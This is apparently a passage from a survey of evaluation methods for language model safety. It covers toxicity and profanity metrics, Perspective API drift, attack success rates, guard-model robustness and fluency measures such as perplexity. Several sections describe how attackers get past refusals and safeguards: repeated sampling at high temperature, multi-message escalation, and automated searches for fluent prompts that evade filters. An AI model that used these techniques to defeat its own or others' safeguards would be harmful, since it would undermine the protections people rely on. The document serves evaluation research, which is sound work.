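Suppose an evaluator draws three continuations for each of two prompts. The first prompt's continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the second's score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The two maxima are 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected maximum toxicity is 0.5. Only the first prompt has a continuation that scores at least 0.5, so the toxicity probability is 1/2. The mean of all six scores is about 0.27, and the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that are toxic, is 1/6. If the 0.7 were 0.49, the toxicity probability would drop to zero, but the expected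 maximum would fall only to about 0.40.

Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening. Both of their measures rise with the number of continuations, because each extra one is another chance to produce something toxic. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 48% on harmless openings means that 48% of those openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. If every opening carried the same risk, only 2.6% of continuations would have to be toxic to produce that figure. The real share must be higher, since some openings are riskier than others, but it could still be far below 48%.

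PPLM's smaller number of draws could have changed its ranking. If every opening carried the same risk, its rate would rise from 17% after 10 draws to 37% after 25. Uneven risk would make the increase smaller, so the rate after 25 draws is between those figures. Further training on non-toxic text had a rate of 23%, which is within that range, so the published numbers don't establish whether PPLM did better.

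RealToxicityPrompts drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale because toxic sentences are rare online, so its prompts don't represent ordinary use. A model's overall score on such a set shows how it performs on a deliberately difficult mix of prompts. These scores are useful for comparing models if the scoring instrument stays the same.

### The rise and closure of Perspective API

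Most of this research used Perspective to count profanity. Jigsaw built it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, as Jigsaw's *Research* page explains, and offered it free from 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments. Researchers valued its speed, simple scores and coverage of 18 languages. Once benchmarks adopted it, later researchers had a strong reason to use it too, because they wanted comparable results.

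Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 tested it as a baseline for detecting abuse, and 18 were critiques.

The results were less comparable than researchers had assumed because Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it, and users couldn't choose an older version. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts text and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the highest quarter of the scale, about 5,000 remained there. The profanity score shifted less than the threat score, but about as much as the toxicity score.

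Updates to Perspective, a toxicity classifier, made newer models look safer than older ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a large language model benchmark that was less than six months old. The fraction of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd place although its outputs were the same. The expected maximum toxicity of a detoxification method published a few months earlier dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who compared a new method's scores with older published scores could therefore have mistaken an update to Perspective for progress.

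Perspective was also used to help train systems that it later scored. Gehman and colleagues, for example, further trained GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents with the lowest Perspective scores, then used Perspective to evaluate the resulting model. PPLM's steering classifier was trained on data from one of Jigsaw's public competitions. Of the methods they compared, only the word ban used neither Perspective's scores nor Jigsaw's data, and it barely reduced toxicity. The other methods' better results may be real, but part of the difference could come from fitting Perspective's particular scoring patterns.

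Such overlap has continued. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) trains a model on Jigsaw's labelled comments to score possible next words for toxicity. If Jigsaw's Perspective grades a generator steered by that model, labels from the same organisation shape both the training and the test, so a generator that has learned Jigsaw's errors can score better than one that avoids them. Hartmann and colleagues add that a filter based on Perspective removes too much African American English from training text, and that a later test with Perspective can't reveal the loss.

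Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Pozzobon and colleagues had advised researchers always to rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones, which will be impossible with Perspective after it closes.

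Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still run a new classifier on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective. The release contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers must obtain from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. Researchers also can't use the scores to determine how Perspective would have rated a new model's output.

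### What researchers use instead

No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, runs on the researcher's own computer, so an update can't change old results unnoticed. But it was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions and uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. This makes it unreliable for judging friendly swearing, though that matters less to an evaluator who only wants to count swear words.

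OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. Researchers reach it through a name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change without their knowledge, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma avoid this problem because anyone can download them and keep the same copy. They also accept a written policy, so an evaluator can specify, for example, whether a quoted swear word counts. However, teams that use the same model with different policies are measuring different things.

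Many users are moving to general language models. Discourse, which makes online forum software, recommends that its Perspective users switch to its plugin for these models. The paper *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* also uses general language models, which make some labelling errors but can judge far more text than people could.

For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, or reporting results from calibrated, downloadable classifiers alongside them. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge should publish its settings and full prompt. Evaluators who report a profanity rate also need to publish the word list or policy, the threshold and the unit of counting, because changing any of these can alter the rate even if the generator stays the same.

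## How is profanity measured when someone tries to provoke it?

Evaluators often summarise a generator's behaviour under attack as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals achieved. A goal is something an attacker might want from the generator, such as an obscene insult or a swear word in the translation of a polite letter. For $n$ goals with $K$ outputs each:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \le K} J(y_{ik})$$

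Here $J(y_{ik})$ is 1 if the judge counts output $k$ for goal $i$ as a success, so the maximum is 1 if at least one of the $K$ outputs succeeds. With one output per goal, the attack success rate for profanity equals the profanity rate on attacked input. With more outputs, the attack success rate can be much higher. Suppose an evaluator collects 20 outputs for each of 50 goals, and 25 of the 1,000 outputs are profane, each for a different goal. The profanity rate is 2.5%, but the attack success rate is 50%.

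### What the rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. If 65% of treated patients are alive after three years, that figure estimates the probability of three-year survival for all similar patients. Nobody would compare it with another treatment's two-year survival rate. The researchers argue that published attack success rates often invite such comparisons, because each rate estimates a probability that depends on the chosen distribution of goals, attack conditions and success criterion.

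The goals should represent what the evaluator wants to prevent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an evaluation by Chu and colleagues and found that many asked for nothing forbidden. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of 31% to 52% for these prompts without any attack. Some of the answers counted as successes were probably harmless responses to harmless questions. A profanity test has the same problem if it includes a request to explain the history of a swear word, because a good answer may have to use the word.

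The conditions cover what the attacker knows, how much effort the attacker can spend and how the generator is set up. Some attackers put their request in a fictional frame, some disguise its wording, and some have a program search for an input that works. The result can depend heavily on the type of attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. At the same threshold, it blocked all 100 prompts that carried a machine-made string of odd tokens and none of the 100 attack prompts written in fluent sentences.

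The criterion specifies which outputs count as successful attacks. A separate judge applies it, and may do so badly. A precise criterion can still be a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of calling a response unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". For profanity, "contains a listed swear word" is equally precise and much more sensible, but under this criterion an attack succeeds even if the chatbot repeats the user's swear word while declining to use it.

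### One attempt or many

Repeated attempts increase the risk of profanity in the same way as extra sentences in a conversation. After $K$ independent attempts, each with a probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. A model that gives a profane reply 1% of the time will therefore give at least one in 100 attempts with a probability of 63%. Even much rarer failures add up:

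| Chance of profanity per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

Researchers have sometimes compared attacks that had very different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established attack called GCG succeeded on 31%. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the new method drew 392 responses per goal, using 49 decoding settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. GCG took 500 steps to search for an attack text but then drew only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time, so the two rates don't establish which attack is better.

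Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment to test whether the decoding settings themselves made the model less safe. One setting is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks improbable tokens. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, a swear word that was 100 times less likely than the most likely word becomes only 10 times less likely. The success rate for a single response still stayed at about 20% under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the success rate over 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

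An average over goals can hide this kind of difference. Suppose an attacker always succeeds on 20 of 100 goals against one model and never on the others, but has a 20% chance of success on every goal against a second model. The average success rate for a single attempt is 20% against both. After 49 attempts per goal, the attacker has achieved only 20% of the goals against the first model but almost all of them against the second. In the experiment, higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many goals but raised it slightly above zero for others, and 49 attempts were often enough to succeed on those.

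Simply repeating a prompt can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' evaluation, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat and drew 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for one response per prompt, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods when each had about 50 attempts. Most of the other methods scored below 60% on Llama 2. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and the harmless prompts in the set raise all of them. But an attack with 50 attempts should at least beat 50 plain repetitions, and most of these methods apparently didn't.

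The right number of attempts depends on the product. Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot of a company's chatbot needs only one profane reply and may be willing to try hundreds of times. An attacker has fewer chances against a translation service that blocks an account after three abusive inputs. An evaluator can publish the success rate for several values of $K$ so readers can pick the one that fits. The report should at least state the number of attempts, as Gray Swan's public tracker of AI hazards does. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes the tracker's result for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which hidden instructions compromised 2.3% of the time "within 15 attacks".

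Evaluators can also report how much an attacker must spend to succeed. The research nonprofit FAR.AI did this in July for weapons and cyberattack requests (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, looking for any that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could only estimate that the cost for each was above $14,200. A cost is easier to interpret than a success rate reported without the number of attempts, but it still depends on which attacks the evaluator tries. If it includes the fee for using the model, an expensive model will also look safer than a cheap one that withstands the same number of attempts.

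### Attacks over several messages

Attackers can also respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or building up to it over several messages. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-message attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% for single prompts to 73% for multi-message attacks. For GPT-5.4, it rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%.

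By contrast, attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate for single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models for conversations, at about 8%. If both tests had used the same goals and opening messages, an attacker who could continue after a refusal would have done at least as well as one who had to stop. The tests must therefore have differed in their goals or wording as well as in length, so the gap between a model's two rates doesn't measure only the effect of a longer conversation. Cisco (2026) nevertheless recommends manually reviewing any model for which the gap exceeds 15 percentage points.

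The model's settings also made a large difference. With reasoning off, Grok 4.1 Fast had an attack success rate of 88% in conversations, the highest in the study. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the rate. Help Net Security reports that none of the public benchmarks or model documentation Cisco's researchers reviewed mentioned such differences. An attack success rate therefore applies to a model with particular settings, and the evaluator needs to publish those settings.

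### How the judge's errors change the result

The formula for a judge's effect on a profanity rate also applies to an attack success rate with one response per goal. Here $a$ is the true probability that an attack succeeds, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

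Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can appear to differ. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems A and B. On A's outputs, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. On B's outputs, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. Its accuracy is 80% on both, because it correctly labels 76% of the successes and 84% of the failures for A, and 90% and 70% for B. The expected rates are:

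$$\text{A: } 0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46$$

$$\text{B: } 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

System B looks 14 percentage points worse, although the only difference is in how the judge reads its outputs. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, but an evaluator who knows both error rates for each system can solve the formula for $a$:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

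This gives 0.30/0.60, or 0.5, for both systems. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of outputs from each system separately. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers rarely do this.

Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful behaviour. Judges can also be biased in favour of one attack over another. Some attacks may make a model produce incoherent replies, which a judge can wrongly flag as harmful. Huang and colleagues' judge flagged replies that contained only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text. They had to filter these out because otherwise a generator that returned nothing would have scored as unsafe.

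False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of clean replies, independently each time, it has a 78% chance of flagging at least one of 50 clean replies. A model that never swears would then appear to fail on 78% of the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues assumed a perfect judge when they discussed repeated sampling, so some of the 83% they measured may be false alarms. An evaluator can check for this by having people read the one reply per goal that the judge counted as a success.

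### Testing safeguards in layers

Companies often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards one at a time, and then together, on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safety training. They used 100 harmful requests and ran each attack three times, which gave 300 attempts for each combination of safeguard and attack. In the strongest attack, a program that knew which safeguard it faced searched for a fluent prompt that would get past it. A language model graded the responses. The table gives the attack success rates for some of the safeguards:

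| Safeguard | Plain request | Fixed attack text | Search for a fluent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Filter for improbable text | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Vote over slightly altered copies of the request | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Guard model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Only the guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests and responses, gave strong protection against the search. Five of the other six safeguards had rates within the margin of error for the undefended model (0.69 to 0.79), and the sixth, the vote, lowered the rate modestly. The filter and the vote would both have looked excellent if tested only with the fixed attack text. The guard model's rate also depended on the attack. It was 0.03 against the search but 0.19 against a second attack, in which a language model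 rewrote its own prompts, even though the second attack used only a thirtieth of the search's budget.

Combining two safeguards works best when they fail on different inputs. If two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through only 1%. If their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of inputs that gets past both is:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

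With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the probability that both safeguards fail is 6.4%, compared with 1% if failures were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 among the safeguards other than the guard model. However, they attacked each safeguard separately, so the correlations show whether an attacker could get the same requests past both safeguards, possibly with different prompts. Two separate runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. Most of the overlap therefore probably arose because some requests are easier to get the model to fulfill than others, whatever the safeguard.

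An evaluator has to test the combined system directly, because results for the separate parts don't reliably predict its behaviour. In every comparison precise enough to be informative, more attacks got past the combined safeguards than Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted from the separate results. The combined system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% that the separate results implied.

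### When the grader declines to judge

The language model that graded these responses sometimes refused to do so, presumably because the text was harmful. This grader abstention happened for 240 of 8,003 responses, and 197 of those 240 came from the search attack. A simple program might count each abstention as a failed attack, which would make a generator look safer when its output is bad enough for the grader to refuse. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had done this, they would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for every safeguard except the guard model, which is about as large as the whole benefit of the vote.

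To avoid this, they recorded abstentions separately and gave those responses to a second grader from another developer. That grader judged all 240 and found 167 to be successful attacks. They also calculated the rate twice, counting every abstention first as a failure and then as a success. For the undefended model, this gave a range of 0.66 to 0.75. An evaluator without a second grader can still publish such a range.

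The grader also changed its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded in 4.7% of cases when it received exactly the same request twice. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses without knowing the grader's verdicts or which safeguard had been in use. The researcher counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 under the automatic labels. The grader had abstained or contradicted itself on most of these responses, so the disagreement would be smaller on typical ones. Using the researcher's labels raised the attack success rates by at most 6 points. That is far too little to explain the difference between 0.03 and 0.74, but enough that small differences between the other safeguards don't mean much.

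A word list gives a result for every text, which is one advantage of using it to count profanity. An evaluator who uses a language model to judge obscene text should check how often the model declines.

### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, an industry association that develops tests for AI systems, has proposed a measure of how much attacks add to a system's ordinary failures. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) define the Resilience Gap as:

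$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

The safe rate is the share of responses that don't violate a written safety standard. The test starts with 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, taken from MLCommons' existing safety test, AILuminate. A program sends the system each prompt unchanged, then several attacked versions of it. The same language model judges all the responses. Goel and colleagues also grade both safe rates from Poor to Excellent by comparing each system with a reference system.

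In a test of 39 openly available text systems, the average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. The results were published without the systems' names. All 39 scored lower under attack, and 35 also received a lower grade, including six that fell by two grades.

None of the 12 hazards is profanity. Hate and sexual content come closest, and they show why a gap needs to be read together with the two rates behind it:

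| Hazard | Safe rate without attack | Safe rate under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 points |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 points |
| All 12 hazards | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 points |

Sexual content has the smallest Resilience Gap of any hazard, but also the lowest safe rate under attack. The systems often produced it without an attack, so attacks made less difference. For the same reason, a generator that swore in every reply would have a gap of zero.

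The gap also depends on which attacks are included. The average weights every technique equally, although some were highly effective and others almost useless. Adding more useless ones would shrink the gap without making any system safer. A real attacker would drop the techniques that don't work. The benchmark also leaves out attacks that use a program to search for a successful prompt, the kind that raised Alotaibi and Ahmed's rate from 0.07 to 0.74.

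Using one judge for both measurements doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make more mistakes on responses to attacked prompts. Goel and colleagues checked their judge on 921 labelled items after applying the attack techniques to them. It passed 17.1% of the violating responses and flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. If the same error rates applied to ordinary prompts, the judge would on average flag at least 29.7% of responses. It flagged only 20.1%, so it probably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts than on attacked ones.

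Part of the measured gap may therefore consist of extra false alarms. If the error rates do hold for the attacked prompts, correcting the measured unsafe rate of 39.9% gives:

$$\frac{0.399 - 0.297}{0.829 - 0.297} \approx 0.19$$

The true unsafe rate under attack would then be about 19%, less than half the measured rate. This estimate is rough because the 921 items may not be typical of the benchmark's responses. The attacks probably made the systems less safe, but how much is uncertain. Goel and colleagues themselves call the judge's accuracy too low for a finished security benchmark.

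This version of the benchmark (0.5) was a draft, with version 1.0 planned for the first quarter of 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) released a version 0.7 methodology for classifying attacks on a single prompt. In June, the MLCommons website still listed the benchmark as version 0.5. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* page gave results only for unnamed systems, so developers can't yet use the benchmark to compare named products.

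### Prompts that the safeguard has not seen

The 1,200 AILuminate prompts are public, so developers could train their safeguards on them. A safeguard trained on a public test may do much worse against a real attacker. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for signs of this by testing ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guardrail overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points.

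Some of these drops are misleading because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through will score much higher on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught about 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Its drop came almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its drop reflects worse detection.

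The cause of that drop is less clear. Qwen3Guard-8B may have encountered the public prompts in training, but the new prompts were also harder to recognise as harmful. Many of the public prompts are open requests for something harmful, such as a program to hijack a computer. The new ones often resemble ordinary business requests. In one, a supposed supplier asks how to access a company's database. Young, who wrote prompts in styles that he expected to succeed, acknowledges that he can't separate these explanations with his results. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

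A fairer test would use new prompts that match the public ones in kind and difficulty, with the same share of harmless requests. For profanity, an evaluator could write new provocations to match each public one and keep them private. If the safeguard did worse on the private set, the most likely reason would be its prior exposure to the public prompts.

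## How is fluency measured?

Fluency concerns only how a text reads, so an insult or a wrong answer can be fluent. Perplexity is the most common measure of fluency in tests of safeguards, and a program can compute it for any text without human help. The alternatives need examples of good writing, a second trained model or human readers.

### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, an evaluator runs a finished text through a language model, the scorer, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$:

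$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/256. The formula is equivalent to inverting the $T$-th root of this product. Here $T$ is 4 and the fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the scorer's uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token has a probability of 1.

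*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), which uses the same formula to check reconstructed messages, calls perplexity a weak proxy for fluency. Perplexity can detect garbled text without a correct version to compare it with. In the Reddit study by Tran and colleagues, for instance, it nearly tripled when a program deleted the restricted words and left broken sentences. But perplexity measures only how improbable a text is, and a text can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar.

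### When two perplexities are comparable

Perplexities can be compared only if they come from the same scorer, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), on the same kind of text. A larger or newer scorer usually predicts text better, so it gives lower perplexities for the same sentences. The tokenizer matters because the formula averages over tokens. If a sentence has a total probability of 1/4,096, its perplexity is 8 when the tokenizer splits it into four tokens and 4 when it splits it into six.

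Perplexity can vary greatly with the kind of text, even when the same model does the scoring. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) used GPT-2 to score scientific abstracts written by several models. For DeepSeek-R1 8B, the average perplexity was 27.40 when the model simplified abstracts and 37.47 when it wrote them from titles alone. Because the task changed, the higher score doesn't show that the model's grammar got worse. For the same reason, comparing one system's perplexity on restaurant reviews with another's on chatbot replies can't show which system writes better.

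Evaluators also need to average the results in the same way. Suppose nine outputs of equal length have a perplexity of 20 and a tenth has a perplexity of 1,000. The mean is 118, but averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating gives about 30. The one bad output accounts for most of the first figure, while the second is closer to the typical perplexity of 20.

### When a model scores its own text

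Some researchers use the same model to write the text and to score it. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) calls this score self-perplexity and warns that its absolute values can't be compared across models. In that study, human-written text generally had a higher self-perplexity than the models' own text because people don't follow a model's preferred patterns, so the higher score doesn't mean that human writing is less fluent.

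A safeguard makes self-scoring even less reliable because it changes the model's probabilities. Suppose refusal training leads the model to give each token of a particular apology a probability of 0.99. The model's perplexity for that apology is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, which is close to the best possible score of 1. A flaw introduced by the safeguard, such as repeating a phrase, would score well for the same reason.

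In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of making models write about a chosen subject or avoid toxic text. They didn't know in advance how each method would change a model's probabilities, so they scored fluency with a separate model, OLMo2-13B.

Using the original model without its safeguard as the scorer causes the opposite problem. Where that model rates a swear word as the most likely next word, any replacement is less probable, even if it is equally grammatical. If the replacement is 100 times less likely than the swear word and nothing else changes, the perplexity of a ten-token sentence rises by 58%. An outside scorer trained on profane web text can have the same bias, so a small rise in perplexity after a safeguard removes profanity doesn't prove that the writing is worse.

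### Predictable text and good text

Macocco and colleagues give examples in which perplexity ranks texts almost in the wrong order:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times in a row | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about the population of London | 14.41 |
| The opening of a story about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

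The repetition scores best because the scorer can predict each new "carrot" from the previous ones. The question is correct English but scores worst, partly because "carrot" is an unlikely word after "the sound of the". The scorer also has little context for the first few words, and the question is too short for later words to bring the average down. A safeguard can therefore change perplexity without changing the quality of the sentences. Shortening replies can raise it, and making the model refuse more often can lower it, because stock refusals are predictable too.

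To see how much these errors matter, Macocco and colleagues compared perplexity with fluency ratings from a language model for 48 combinations of models and methods. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if neither tends to rise with the other. The correlation between average perplexity and average fluency was 0. One cause was the repetitive text that some methods produced. Another was text that had a high perplexity because it was original, such as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

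Perplexity may still be informative despite this result. If very low values indicate repetition and very high ones often indicate nonsense, the best texts are in the middle, and a Spearman correlation can be 0 even though an extreme value is a useful warning. The figure also comes only from experiments in which models had to write about a subject such as carrots. Removing toxicity may cause less repetition than forcing a word into every text, so perplexity could measure fluency better there.

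A much simpler statistic, the type-token ratio, correlated with the fluency ratings at 0.81. This ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has six different words out of ten, which gives 0.6, and writing the sentence twice lowers the ratio to 0.3. The correlation is high partly because the rater's instructions gave repetition as an example of unnatural text. The ratio also ignores grammar. "Food is , not worth at all", one of the broken reviews that Zhang and colleagues made by deleting words, has a perfect ratio of 1. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio can detect damage subtler than repetition.

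*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two ideas in a Fluency-Diversity Rate:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(\text{Dist}_2)^2}{\ln(\text{perplexity})}$$

Here $\text{Dist}_2$ is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. The carrot repetition has 17 pairs but only three different ones, so its rate is about 0.02. All six pairs in the question about the carrot's sound are different, so its rate is about 0.26, which puts the two texts in the right order. The formula can still rate refusals too highly, because a short apology has no repeated pairs, and as its perplexity approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the rate grows without limit. An evaluator can detect fixed refusals by measuring diversity over all the outputs together, because a hundred identical apologies contain very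 few different pairs.

The penalty for rare words needs a separate correction. One option is the syntactic log-odds ratio, which subtracts what the words would contribute by their frequency alone:

$$\text{SLOR} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\ln p(\text{text}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t)\right)$$

In this formula, $p(w_t)$ is the token's overall frequency. An uncommon word lowers both terms, so it no longer counts against the text just for being uncommon, but an ordinary word in a strange position still counts against it.

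Evaluators also use perplexity to check whether a safeguard has damaged a model, by measuring how well the safeguarded model predicts human-written text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can select the wrong model. It proves that if a model of a common type predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence with very low perplexity that the same model predicts incorrectly. The proof doesn't establish how often such sequences occur in practice.

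They also find that a model that becomes more confident without becoming sufficiently more accurate will have a worse perplexity than a less confident model. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two tokens. Model A picks the right one 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8, so its perplexity is about 1.65. Model B is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. When it is wrong, it has given the right token a probability of only 0.01, which raises its perplexity to about 2.01. An evaluator who went by perplexity would therefore pick the less accurate model.

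### Grammar classifiers

Fluency can also be measured with a classifier that labels sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, rather than with a model that predicts words. For English, researchers usually train the classifier on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability. The fluency score is then the share of outputs classified as acceptable, or the classifier's average confidence that they are. Such a classifier doesn't penalise a sentence just for being unexpected, but it needs thousands of labelled sentences for training. It may also misclassify slang and casual reviews if they differ from its training examples, and it isn't trained to reject a grammatical sentence that the generator repeats endlessly.

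This method needs labelled sentences, which has limited it mostly to English. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) study text detoxification, which means rewriting a toxic text in neutral language while keeping its meaning. They explain that earlier researchers had no equivalent of CoLA that covered all the languages they wanted to test, so those researchers measured overlap with human rewrites instead. A multilingual extension called MELA now covers German, Spanish, French and Russian, the languages in *SynthDetoxM*. Moskovskiy and colleagues still used the overlap measure to follow the established procedure, although they call it a coarse approximation of fluency.

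### MAUVE

MAUVE compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection written by people. A language model turns each text into a vector, and a program sorts similar vectors into groups. Let $P$ be the distribution of the human texts over these groups and $Q$ the distribution of the generated ones. The program mixes the two in varying proportions, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$, and measures how far each is from the mixture with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

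$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda) = \sum_j P_j \ln \frac{P_j}{R_{\lambda,j}}$$

The divergence of $Q$ from the mixture is large if the generator writes kinds of text that people don't, and the divergence of $P$ is large if people write kinds that the generator doesn't. The program converts both divergences to values between 0 and 1, plots them as a curve for all values of $\lambda$ and takes the area under the curve. The result is close to 1 if $P$ and $Q$ match.

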